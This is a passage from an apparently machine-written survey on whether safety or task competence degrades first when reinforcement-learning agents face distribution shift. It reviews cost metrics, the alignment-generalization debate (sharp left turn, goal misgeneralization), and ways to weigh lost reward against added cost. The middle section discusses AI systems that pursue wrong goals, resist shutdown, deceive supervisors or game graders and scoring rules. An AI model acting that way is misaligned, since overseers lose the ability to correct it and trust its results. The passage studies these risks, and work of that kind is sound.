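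Even so, measurements of such a robot can make safety appear to fail alone. In its locomotion tests, *SafeExplorer* (2026) assigned the constrained methods a cost of one for each fall that ended an episode and set the limit at 0.05, or one fall in 20 episodes. Suppose a robot earns return evenly along a course, up to 100 for completing it, and all its falls happen nine tenths of the way along. If it falls in one episode out of 20, its average return is 99.5. If a change of floor raises that to one in five, its cost is four times the limit but its average return is still 98. If the falls happened a tenth of the way along instead, the same increase in falls would cut the average return from 95.5 to 82, and the damage to task performance would be obvious too.

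A skill that both safety and the task depend on protects only against the harms it prevents. A walking robot with perfect balance can still step on someone's foot, because avoiding the foot also requires noticing the person. In Liu and colleagues' attacks on sensor readings, safety and return fell together in only two of the six tasks.

### Long chains of steps

A task often succeeds only if every step succeeds. Suppose a robot's delivery has 20 steps, such as finding the right aisle and passing through a door, and the robot completes each with probability 0.99. If the steps are independent, it completes 0.99²⁰, or 82 per cent, of its deliveries. If the probability for each step falls to 0.95 in a new warehouse, the robot completes only 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent.

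Suppose the robot also passes five hazards on each delivery, and its chance of avoiding each one falls from 0.999 to 0.995. The probability of a violation rises from 1 − 0.999⁵, or 0.5 per cent, to 1 − 0.995⁵, or 2.5 per cent. Both error rates have increased fivefold, but most deliveries now fail while 39 in 40 are still free of violations. An operator would see that competence had collapsed but think that safety had hardly changed.

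Much of this contrast comes from the numbers of subgoals and hazards. If the robot has three subgoals and 200 hazards, with the same probabilities as before, its success rate falls only from 97 to 86 per cent, while its violation probability rises from 18 to 63 per cent. Fetching one parcel through a crowded building is more like this second case. The starting point matters too. In the original example, an operator who accepted a violation probability of at most 1 per cent would say that safety had failed, however small the rise looked.

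Robots can also repeat a failed step. If the robot gets one more attempt at each step, and the attempts are independent, its chance of failing a step in the new warehouse drops from 0.05 to 0.0025. It then completes 95 per cent of deliveries instead of 36 per cent. It cannot undo a collision by trying again. Retries therefore help competence more than safety, though they help less if the new conditions make the robot fail in the same way each time.

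Competence and safety can both fail when a driving program faces a long series of difficult situations. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) trained a program to imitate an expert in CARLA, a driving simulator, then tested it in a town absent from its training data. On short routes with one difficult situation each, versions of the program completed 98 or 99 per cent of the distance. Their infraction score, which starts at one and shrinks with each collision or traffic violation, averaged about 0.86. On routes in the same town with around 100 such situations, the program completed 50 per cent of the distance and its infraction score fell to 0.10. The program had no cost budget, so the result concerns long routes more than constrained training.

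### Agents that fail before they meet the hazards

An agent that breaks down early meets fewer hazards, so its cost can fall because its competence has fallen. CARLA's scoring rules once rewarded this. The driving score multiplied the percentage of the route completed by the infraction score. Suppose each kilometre multiplies the infraction score by a factor *I*. After *s* kilometres, the driving score is proportional to

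$$s \, I^{\,s},$$

which is highest at $s = -1/\ln I$. Zimmerlin and colleagues estimated that *I* was 0.43 for their program, so it would score best if it stopped after 1.18 kilometres of a route roughly ten times as long. They tried stopping early with a version trained on all the towns. The share of the route it completed fell from 69 to 11 per cent, but its infraction score rose from 0.04 to 0.43 and its driving score from 0.96 to 5.10. The program had not become any better at driving.

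*PlanT 2.0* (2025) likewise notes that on long routes, a driver with a constant infraction rate may score worse by driving further, and it uses a normalized score that avoids this problem. Zimmerlin and colleagues propose a version that uses the frequency of infractions instead of the running total, which removes any reward for stopping.

Researchers can correct for exposure by dividing the harm by the distance travelled. *TransFuser* (2022) divides the total infractions on all routes by the total kilometres driven. Suppose the delivery robot averages 0.2 contacts on a 100-metre route, or two per kilometre. In a new warehouse, it averages 0.12 contacts before getting stuck after 30 metres. Its contacts per delivery have fallen by 40 per cent and are well within the budget, but its contacts per kilometre have doubled to four.

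Correcting for distance driven can reverse which program looks safer. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) compared a standard driving program with one trained to recognize signs of an approaching collision. The standard program drove about 98 kilometres with 1.65 collisions per kilometre, and the new one drove about 112 kilometres with 1.58. These figures imply that the new program had more collisions in total, roughly 177 compared with 161, even though it had fewer per kilometre.

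*OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, includes algorithms that end an episode once its cost passes the limit, so the agent has no chance to incur more. Several of these algorithms have a reported cost of exactly 25.00, which reflects the stopping rule and doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

Distance is a poor measure of exposure if the hazards are unevenly spread. If most of the people in the warehouse work near the end of the route, a robot that gets stuck after 30 metres may have few contacts per metre only because it never reached them. It is then better to divide the number of contacts by the number of times the robot came near a person. But a robot that fails early has few such encounters. If it passed ten people and touched none, its chance of hitting each person could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

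The right measure depends on the question. For a warehouse manager counting injuries, a stuck robot causes less harm, and cost per delivery is a sensible measure. But that measure is misleading as evidence that the robot still behaves safely after the move, because the robot may have avoided harm only by failing to reach the people it would have hit.

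## The dispute over whether capabilities generalize further than alignment

The broader claim that AI capabilities generalize further than alignment concerns systems that keep their skill in new conditions but use it for something their developers did not intend. A delivery robot that gets stuck before it reaches anyone is not an example, because it has lost its skill. Both sides have relied mostly on general arguments, with a few small experiments.

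### Robust skills and robust goals

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, distinguished two ways a trained system can fail in unfamiliar conditions. It may break, or it may competently pursue an objective other than the intended one. Researchers usually measure robustness by the drop in performance, which can be the same in both cases, so Mikulik proposed measuring the robustness of the system's capabilities and of its objective separately. More robustness is not always better, because a system with the wrong objective may be safer if it gets confused than if it stays capable enough to hinder attempts to shut it down.

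Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure the two quantities. One difficulty is that any blunder can look like skilful pursuit of a strange goal. For example, a robot that keeps driving into a wall could be seen as very good at hitting walls. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* proposed that researchers infer which reward the system seems to pursue in the new environment, train a new system to do equally well on that reward, and count the training steps it needs. Learning to hit a wall takes few steps, so the robot would score low on capability. But the inference can be wrong. Another commenter noted that anyone who treats a clumsy planner as a perfect one will infer a different reward from the one its designers gave it.

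### Feedback from the world

The best-known argument for the broader claim comes from *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argues that contact with reality corrects a system's false beliefs but not its wrong goals. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, so training corrects both the belief and the faulty reasoning behind it. But two systems with different goals may behave identically in every training example, and then nothing in training favours the system with the right goal.

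Suppose one delivery robot aims to deliver packages and another aims to press the "delivered" button. In the training warehouse, the button works only at the customer's desk, so both robots behave the same way. In a new warehouse, the button works anywhere. Both robots soon learn the new floor plan, because a robot with a wrong map runs into walls. But the second robot stops visiting the desks, and no collision or failed prediction will correct this.

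Opponents answer that training corrects bad values as well as false beliefs, because developers grade a system's answers for honesty and helpfulness, and training makes low-graded answers rarer. Proponents reply that graders can penalize only what they notice. Yudkowsky adds that human graders make systematic errors, which an accurate learner will also learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

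More recent arguments for the claim start from the fact that training is never quite what its designers think it is, because data contain errors and tasks have loopholes. Models still gain skill under these conditions because greater skill reduces almost any loss, the measure of error that training tries to lower. A model trained on cookery books by mistake instead of contracts still learns grammar, vocabulary and something about the world. A model that cheats on a programming test may become a better programmer by finding out how to cheat. Good values, however, lower the loss only where the developers have set up the grading correctly. If graders prefer answers that sound confident, a model that admits doubt will score worse than one that hides it.

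One objection is that alignment may need much less training than skill does. A model trained on billions of words already has a detailed representation of what people value, so developers only have to connect that representation to its behavior, and a few thousand graded examples may be enough. But if those examples share a consistent error, they connect the model's behavior to something slightly different from what people value.

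Capable agents may also correct flaws in their skills but not in their values. For example, an AI research assistant might come out of training trusting samples that are too small and liking to bring its supervisor welcome results. Conclusions from small samples fail in later experiments, so the assistant has a reason to change its methods whatever its goals are. It can judge its liking for welcome results only by its other values, which may or may not conflict with it.

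An assistant that wanted to have the values its developers intended would try to remove this liking. But training must first instil that desire, which is itself a value. The contrast between skills and values is also weaker where feedback on skill is slow or unclear. For example, an AI that gives poor advice on military strategy may never find out that the advice was poor.

### A shared core of intelligence

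Soares compares capability to a well with sloping sides. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, so they lead towards the same general competence. A system could use this competence for many different goals, and no comparable slope leads towards the goals its developers want. Soares predicts that competence will at some point increase suddenly and alignment will fail, and he calls this a "sharp left turn".

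On this account, growing competence also works against alignment. Soares imagines developers who train a system in video games to let certain characters remove it from play, to leave the landscape of Minecraft intact and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. The system learns all this easily. When it later becomes competent far outside its training, its good habits of reasoning carry over. Its acceptance of removal does not, because a system that is switched off cannot pursue whatever goal it has. Yudkowsky compares such training to teaching a system that has mastered arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may give that answer on the training problems, but the exception is likely to fail on new ones.

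This argument assumes that general competence is separate from any particular goal and can serve any of them. Opponents doubt that practical systems will be built this way. Perfect planning takes far too much computation, so real systems may depend on many approximations, without a clear division between a planner and its goal. They add that people are the most capable planners known, and few people try to reorganize the world around a single aim. Supporters also cite people, as evidence that some very general ability exists, because people reached the Moon even though natural selection never favoured anyone for building rockets.

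### The analogy with evolution

Soares and Yudkowsky also treat human evolution as the main precedent for the failure of alignment. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people pass on their genes. It gave them hunger and sexual desire, which helped them do so in ancient conditions, but no desire to spread their genes for its own sake. When human abilities grew, people invented contraception. Yudkowsky stresses that human evolution is the only known case of an optimization process producing general intelligence.

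Critics reply that human abilities surged for a reason that does not apply to AI. If a brain makes two learning updates per second, it makes

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.3 \text{ billion}$$

of them in 20 years, while evolution makes one update per generation. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Human culture preserved some of it. If culture passes on just one ten-thousandth of what each person learns, that is still worth about 126,000 updates per generation. Human progress accelerated because so much learning had previously gone to waste. AI developers have never wasted learning on that scale, so they have no similar reserve to release.

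The critics also dispute the comparison between ancient and modern people. Moving a trained robot to a new warehouse is a distribution shift. A modern person, however, is a new brain that has learned from different experience, rather than an ancient person in new surroundings, and so is more like a second robot trained from scratch in the new warehouse. A difference in behaviour between the two robots would reveal little about how either would behave after a move.

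One response replaces evolution with an imaginary engineer who designs the human brain's learning method and innate drives, tests people in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, and then leaves them alone until today. This is closer to AI development, in which programmers write the learning algorithm and the reward. The drives still work as designed, but a taste for sweetness now leads people to ice cream, curiosity leads them to video games, and some take drugs to suppress the appetite the engineer gave them. The engineer would probably be surprised by these outcomes, even though nobody redesigned the brain.

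The two sides disagree about whether evolution's alignment failed. People have not died out, and most still want children, but birth rates in most countries are below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep the population stable. Whether this counts as success depends on the purpose one assigns to evolution or to the imaginary engineer, since neither has a purpose of its own. A single case that can be read in such different ways is weak evidence for either side.

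Critics of the analogy accept that AI progress could still be fast, for instance if AI systems do AI research. But they expect alignment methods to keep working, because methods such as training on human feedback have done so through many changes in how developers build and train models. Supporters answer that those changes were small compared with the ones they fear.

### Whether values are easier to extend than skills

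Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the reverse of the broader claim. The argument starts from a paper on training language models with human feedback. Such training often uses a reward model, which scores answers, and a policy, which produces them. The paper conjectured in passing that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. Millidge thinks this holds widely, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about.

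A reward model is often just a small extra layer on top of a large model, and it works even though developers have seldom put much effort into training it. This suggests that once a model understands the world, learning judgement takes little extra training. It is weaker evidence that the judgement generalizes, since a small layer can fit its training examples well and still score unfamiliar cases badly.

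Millidge also appeals to mathematics, where checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Similarly, people can firmly oppose a pandemic without knowing how to start one. The analogy works well for outcomes that someone can describe plainly. It is weaker for complicated plans, such as one for reorganizing an economy, which can't be checked line by line like a proof. Yudkowsky argues that people will be unable to foresee the consequences of what a highly capable AI proposes.

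Millidge gives uncertainty as another reason. A system that is unsure about the value of something can assume it is bad and avoid it, whereas a system that is unsure how to do something has to explore. This caution requires the system to notice its uncertainty and have a safe alternative. A warehouse robot can usually stop safely, but an unstable aircraft or an insulin controller cannot.

Millidge points out that children know what they want long before they can get it, and that adults rarely mistake a bad situation for a good one. But in both cases people are judging by their own wants, whereas an aligned AI has to act on someone else's. A child's early certainty is therefore equally good evidence that an AI will be certain about goals of its own.

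Millidge acknowledges that a reward model may have weaknesses that a policy can find if it is heavily optimized to score well. Millidge also does not claim to fully understand how to instil values in an agent that learns partly by trial and error, and leaves open whose values an AI should have.

Soares anticipated part of Millidge's argument in 2022, writing that a language model's ability to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions is little evidence either way, since a system can know what people value without pursuing it. Both could be right, because Millidge's reasons mostly concern what a system knows about human values, while Soares's prediction is about how it acts.

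### How much the AI learns by itself

Both sides can also be right, but for different degrees of autonomy. Progress in any field involves producing ideas, keeping the ones that work and building on them. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month can do all of this and come out knowing more mathematics. A chess program can do it too, because the rules of the game determine who has won.

As long as people take part in each round of discovery, they can judge a discovery before the AI acts on it. Judging is then easier than doing, as Millidge argues, and alignment can stay ahead of capability. An AI that goes through many rounds alone creates its own distribution shift, because each discovery creates options that its developers never considered and so never approved or ruled out. Each round also tests the AI's skills, since bad ideas fail, but nothing tests its values in the same way.

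Optimists have several answers. People may stay involved, as they do when they use AI as an assistant, though developers have a reason to remove them because an AI can work faster alone. A well-motivated AI may use its discoveries only for the task it was given. But if it is inventive enough to rethink a scientific problem, it may also rethink what its instructions mean, and it is unclear how to allow the first and prevent the second. Developers can also monitor an AI while it learns and inspect its internal workings, whereas the imaginary engineer left people alone for 100,000 years. It is an open question how well such supervision would work on an AI that keeps changing its own ideas.

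Another optimistic answer is that AI improves gradually, so developers can fix each model's faults before they build a slightly stronger one. This helps if autonomy also grows gradually. But a modest change in training could let a model learn much more by itself without making it much larger.

### The parts of the prediction

The sharp left turn combines several claims, and a person can accept some of them without the others:

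- An AI system becomes competent in many fields for which nobody specifically trained it.
- It becomes competent in all of these fields at about the same time.
- The change is sudden.
- Methods that kept earlier versions aligned stop working during the change.
- People fail to prevent the change or to restore alignment in time, either because they do not notice or because they cannot find a solution.

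The broader claim needs only the wide competence and some failure of the old methods. Missing a new problem, such as a system that deceives its supervisors, would count as a failure even if the methods did not collapse. The claim could be true even if the change took ten years and affected one field after another. Speed matters mostly for the last item, since a slow change gives people more time to act.

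The commentary *Sharp Left Turn* adds that the prediction is about a mechanism, not just a past trend of capabilities generalizing further than alignment. Examples in which capabilities persist after alignment fails therefore support the prediction only if something like the proposed mechanism causes them.

### The coin experiment

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and passes enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still navigated the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, and the *International AI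 Safety Report 2026* still uses the experiment to explain the idea.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill. Let τ be a record of what the agent did. They compare how probable τ is if the agent pursues some reward *R* with how probable it is if the agent is just some program *d* that pursues nothing:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

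where η is the probability given to each reward or program in advance. If the agent earns little of the intended reward and *p*<sub>agt</sub> is, on average, larger than *p*<sub>dev</sub>, its goal has misgeneralized. This partly answers Mikulik's worry about measurement, although the result depends on the probabilities chosen in advance. The researchers calculated both quantities in a small grid world.

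The experiment showed that an agent can keep its skill while pursuing the wrong target. It is poor evidence that this happens more often than the reverse, because the researchers moved the coin but left the enemies, obstacles and jumping physics unchanged. If they had kept the coin at the end of the level and halved the agent's jump height, the agent would probably have kept its goal and lost its skill.

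A little variety in training also helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, describes agents that trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level and then found coins anywhere. Mazes required more variety. Agents that trained with cheese near the upper right corner kept heading for the corner until the area in which the cheese could appear was quite large.

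Success rates can mislead, because a character that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59 per cent of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The paper also describes an agent that kept learning in the test levels without reward information. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

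Later work has asked whether researchers can predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects and gave each object a single score for each agent. For about 90 per cent of the pairs they had not used to set the scores, they could predict which object the agent would choose more often.

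The agents also continued to prefer features of the first target after training on the second, even when the second lacked those features. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but in a maze test by Langosco and colleagues, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. The feature an agent adopts as its goal therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

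Brown and Young also built a simple model of the training process that predicted agents' choices from their training history, including kinds of history they had not used to fit it. Training may thus constrain an agent's goal more than Soares's term "free parameter" suggests. Still, predicting which wrong goal an agent will adopt is easier than giving it the right one. These results also come from small mazes, and larger systems continue to surprise researchers. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) cites language models that became broadly misaligned after training on narrow sets of bad examples.

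### What experiments could settle

The two sides disagree first about what has to generalize. Millidge's argument is about judging outcomes and Soares's is about pursuing them, so an experiment should test both in the same system. Researchers could ask an agent to rate possible outcomes in an unfamiliar environment, then let it act there. If its ratings remained sound but its actions did not, its knowledge of values would have generalized further than their influence on its behaviour.

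They also disagree about whether imperfect training harms values more than skills. Researchers could test this by deliberately introducing errors into, for example, 5 per cent of the answers that teach a skill and 5 per cent of the grades that teach a value. They should use both random and consistent errors, because random ones may cancel out. They would then need to test both the skill and the value in new conditions.

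The argument about self-repair can be tested in a similar way. Researchers could give an agent a faulty method and a faulty goal, let it keep learning from its own results without graders, and see which fault it corrects. They could also vary how often people review its work to test whether alignment weakens as autonomy grows. A positive result in a small system would support the proposed mechanism, but a negative one would leave open what happens in an AI that makes discoveries its supervisors cannot follow.

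The hardest disagreement to test is whether very high competence undermines alignment. Soares concedes that most of the advance evidence is already available, and that people who are sceptical now are likely to remain so until it is too late. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, and so might AI systems that pass important thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. Experiments can contribute to that understanding, but seeing whether such systems avoid a sharp left turn requires building them.

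Even the feasible experiments need a common scale for skill and alignment, which is as hard to choose as a fair scale for return and cost.

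## How to compare lost reward with added cost

The scale researchers use to compare return with cost can change which one appears to have worsened more under a distribution shift. One small experiment with simulated robots shows this clearly because its results are mixed.

### Robots in a hallway

In *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Knight and Achiam (2020) trained robots to travel down a cluttered hallway using a depth camera. A robot earned reward for moving forward and incurred a cost for touching an obstacle. During training, the obstacles were walls whose positions varied slightly between episodes. The researchers then replaced the walls with poles, or with simulated people who moved as in motion-capture recordings. The two robots were Point, which controls its heading and speed directly, and Doggo, which has four legs and must learn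 to walk.

The table compares robots that trained among walls and then received no further training with robots that trained from scratch among the new obstacles.

| Robot and obstacles | Return, trained on site | Return, transferred | Cost, trained on site | Cost, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1090 | 756 | 0.4 | 1000 |
| Point, people | 1040 | 935 | 16 | 5.5 |
| Doggo, poles | 800 | 877 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
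| Doggo, people | 965 | 946 | 2.2 | 3.9 |

Training limited cost to 0.01 units per step, and an episode lasted at most 1000 steps, so the budget for a full episode was 10 units. Knight and Achiam concluded that the transferred robots did nearly as well as the ones trained on site. That conclusion is fair for three of the rows, but Point's cost among poles was 100 times the budget.

The table does not show how the same robots performed among walls. It therefore measures what an operator gives up by not training on site, which may differ from how much the robot's performance dropped when it moved. For example, if Doggo's cost among walls was 5, the move to the poles made it safer, even though a robot trained there would have been safer still.

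The cost also counts contact with people and poles differently. Because people can fall on a robot, the researchers counted only its first contact with each person. They counted repeated contact with poles, and Knight and Achiam warn that a transferred robot can get stuck among them. A cost of 1000 in 1000 steps may therefore be a single failure to get free, counted at every step. If the researchers had counted only the first contact with each pole, the cost might have been only a few, and rescaling the costs afterwards cannot correct for that difference.

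### Percentage change

The simplest comparison divides each change by its starting value:

$$\frac{J_1-J_0}{J_0} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{C_1-C_0}{C_0},$$

where the subscript 0 marks the reference value and 1 the value after the shift. Among poles, the transferred Point had 31 per cent less return than its counterpart and 249,900 per cent more cost. Doggo's cost was 72 per cent higher among poles and 77 per cent higher among people, while its return was 10 per cent higher and 2 per cent lower. Three of the four rows seem to support the thesis that safety fails first.

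Yet Doggo's extra cost was only 1.3 units among poles and 1.7 among people, under a budget of 10. When the starting cost is near zero, even a small increase is large as a percentage. If the Point trained among poles had started with a cost of 4 instead of 0.4, still well within the budget, its increase would have dropped to 24,900 per cent.

Percentages of return have a different weakness, because they change when a designer adds a constant to the reward. In several tasks in *CRAX*, the robot receives a constant bonus for each step it stays upright. A bonus of 1 per step would add 1000 to the return of every full-length episode. Point's returns among poles would then rise from 1090 and 756 to 2090 and 1756, and its loss would fall from 31 per cent to 16 per cent, even though its behaviour was the same.

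Dividing one percentage by another can give an unstable measure. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) compares methods by dividing the percentage reduction in cost by the percentage loss of return, both relative to an agent trained without constraints. In one task, that agent's return was only 1.50 and one method's was −9.05, a loss of 703 per cent. When the researchers subtracted one standard deviation from each return, the loss rose to 1,283 per cent. In another task, the same kind of adjustment reversed the order of the two leading methods.

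### Budgets and normalized scores

Checking only whether the robot meets its budget avoids division. With a budget of 10, Point among poles is the only case that goes from safe to unsafe. Among people, the Point trained on site is over the budget and the transferred one is within it. Knight and Achiam rank any policy under the limit above any policy over it, so by their rule the transferred robot is better despite its lower return.

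But if the budget were 3, both Doggos trained on site would meet it, with costs of 1.8 and 2.2, and both transferred Doggos would exceed it, with costs of 3.1 and 3.9. The transferred Doggos' returns would be as good as before, so they would look competent but unsafe. A yes-or-no test also can't distinguish a cost of 10.1 from a cost of 1000.

Benchmarks often set cost limits by convention. *CRAX* applies a limit of 25 to all eight of its tasks, although the cost counts forbidden footfalls in one task and measures how far a foot enters a hazard zone in another. In two tasks at the easiest level, even an agent trained without constraints stays under 25, so meeting the limit there is no evidence that safety training worked. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) also sets a limit for return. Its tasks are industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power stations, for which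 an optimization program can find the best possible return. It counts a problem as reasonably solved if an agent gets within 35 per cent of that return with a cost below 25. The best possible return is a sound reference point, but the thresholds of 35 per cent and 25 are not derived from the problems.

Many benchmarks report normalized scores instead. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses, apart from a factor of 100 on return,

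$$J_{\text{norm}}=\frac{J-J_{\text{low}}}{J_{\text{high}}-J_{\text{low}}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}}=\frac{C+\epsilon}{d+\epsilon}.$$

Here *J*<sub>low</sub> and *J*<sub>high</sub> are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero when the budget is zero. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) still uses this approach, without the ε, and calls a policy safe if its normalized cost is at most 1.

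These scores work well for ranking methods on one task, but they are a poor way to compare return with cost. A change of 0.3 is 30 per cent of the recorded range for return, but 30 per cent of a chosen budget for cost. Normalized return can't fall far below zero unless the agent does worse than anything on record, whereas cost has no upper limit, and Point's normalized cost among poles is 100. When the budget is zero, normalized cost depends mainly on ε. A cost of 2 becomes 3 if ε is 1, and 21 if ε is 0.1.

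### Putting a price on overshoot

Another approach is to convert excess cost into lost return. The penalized return is

$$J_{\text{pen}} = J - w\,\max(0,\; C-d),$$

where *w* is the number of points of return that one unit of overshoot is worth. Mankowitz and colleagues set *w* to 1000 and describe this as an equal trade-off. They measured cost as an average per step, over episodes of 1000 steps, so their weight amounts to one point of return per unit of cost in the episode.

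With a weight *w* of 1 on overshoot, the penalized return of the transferred Point among poles is 756 − 990 = −234, compared with 1090 for the one trained on site. Overshoot accounts for 990 points of the difference and lost return for 334. Lost return is the larger part at any weight below 334/990, or about 0.34. Among people, the Point trained on site has a penalized return of 1040 − 6*w* and the transferred one has 935, so the transferred robot is better only if *w* is above 17.5. Doggo never exceeds the budget, so its extra cost doesn't count at any weight.

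The weight can also change how algorithms rank. Mankowitz and colleagues averaged results over changed environments for several versions of one algorithm. The version that protected both return and the constraint against the worst case had the highest return and the lowest overshoot, so it ranks first at every weight. The next two swap places if the weight rises from 1,000 to about 2,400. If researchers report the weight at which the conclusion changes, they don't have to defend a single choice of weight, and readers can judge whether the reported value is plausible.

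Ramanujam and colleagues do something similar, because they think that a single score hides the trade-off. They set aside every algorithm that another one beats on both return and violations. They then score the rest as

$$S_\alpha = \alpha \tilde J - (1-\alpha)\tilde C$$

for 101 values of α between 0 and 1, after rescaling return and violations to run from 0 to 1. They concede that rescaling can shrink large differences in violations. Suppose someone compares only the two Points among people, and rescaling turns the higher value of each measure into 1 and the lower into 0. The two robots then tie at α = 0.5, and they would still tie there if their costs differed by 10,000 instead of 10.5. Varying *w* in the original units avoids this problem.

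### The multiplier as an exchange rate

The Lagrange multiplier offers a price that nobody has to invent. Under standard conditions, as *CLAUSE* (2025) states for CMDPs,

$$\frac{\partial J^*(d)}{\partial d} = \lambda^*,$$

where *J*\*(*d*) is the best return possible under the budget *d*. The optimal multiplier λ\* is therefore the extra return that one more unit of budget would allow, which economists call a shadow price. Chamon, Paternain and Ribeiro (2020), in *Counterfactual Programming for Optimal Control*, use the same relation for problems with smooth, convex objectives and constraints, where some solution meets every constraint with room to spare.

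The delivery robot described earlier could mix a cautious policy with a reckless one. The reckless policy earns 20 more points but makes 0.5 more contacts, so one contact is equivalent to 40 points of return. If a wet floor cuts the robot's return from 84 to 76 and raises its contacts from 0.2 to 0.3, the robot loses 8 points of return, and the added contacts are equivalent to losing another 0.1 × 40 = 4 points. Competence has suffered more than safety, even though contacts rose by 50 per cent and return fell by less than 10 per cent.

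This price measures the return an operator forgoes by keeping to a budget. An operator who knowingly chose a budget of 0.2 turned down 40 points per extra contact. The price does not measure how severe an injury is, and an operator who chooses a looser budget will usually get a lower price for the same injury.

The multiplier also converts cost into return accurately only for small changes in the budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best return is a concave function of the budget, so each further unit of budget adds no more return than the one before. In the *CRAX* experiments, cutting a Lagrangian algorithm's budget from 25 to 15 lost much more return than raising it from 25 to 35 gained. A multiplier from training therefore can't sensibly be used to convert Point's overshoot of 990 units into return.

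The multiplier may even be zero. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a zero multiplier means slightly relaxing the constraint brings no first-order gain. Anyone who used it as an exchange rate would give added harm no weight. Mankowitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker whose multiplier fell to zero before a change in thigh length made it violate its constraint, so using that multiplier would have ignored the added harm.

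Researchers also can't reuse a multiplier from another task to weight cost against reward. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports the largest fixed multiplier that left an agent with more than 75 per cent of its unconstrained return. It was 30 for a point robot that had to reach goals, 10 for a car, and 1 in a third environment. A multiplier may also swing up and down within a single training run, as *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports, so its average over late training is a better weight than its last value.

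### Log-odds and probit

When both measures are shares of episodes, researchers can compare the share in which the robot completes its task with the share in which it causes no harm. Suppose a delivery robot's share of completed deliveries falls from 90 to 80 per cent and its share of harmless episodes falls from 99 to 97 per cent. Competence has fallen five times as far in percentage points, but the failure rate has doubled while the rate of harmful episodes has tripled.

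Two transformations stretch the scale near 0 and 100 per cent, where a small difference in percentage points can be a large difference in reliability:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \operatorname{probit}(p)=\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The logit is also called the log-odds. For the delivery robot, the results are as follows.

| Scale | Fall in completed deliveries | Fall in harmless deliveries |
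|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 10 | 2 |
| Log-odds | 0.81 | 1.12 |
| Probit | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Safety has declined less, more, or by almost the same amount, depending on the row.

The best argument for these scales comes from image recognition. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on a new test set against their accuracy on the original one, the points often lie close to a straight line. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) measured this fit for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The line explained about 98 per cent of the variation on plain axes and more than 99 per cent on probit or logit axes. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also found a better fit on the transformed axes, especially when the models ranged from very poor to very good.

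The data give little reason to prefer log-odds to probit, so they can't settle a case like the delivery robot's. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) also found that probit plots were not always straight on its test sets, and *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) argues that the good probit fit may be partly luck. All of this work concerns classifiers, and the harm an agent causes may follow a different pattern. A robot with no recorded violations has infinite log-odds, so researchers need to use a confidence limit for its true violation rate. Knight and Achiam's results can't be put on either scale, because an average cost of 3.1 doesn't show how many episodes were free of contact.

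Still, the plots suggest a fairer test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) describes effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy after a shift minus the accuracy that a line fitted to ordinary models predicts from its accuracy before the shift. Researchers could fit such a line to agents' task success and check whether the agents' rate of harmless episodes falls below it. If it does, safety has declined more than a task skill that was equally reliable before the shift.

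Agents may succeed at their task 80 per cent of the time and avoid harm 99 per cent of the time, so the fitted line would have to extend far beyond its data. A limit on something harmless, such as crossing a painted boundary, could supply data points in the right range.

### Distance to the first unacceptable level

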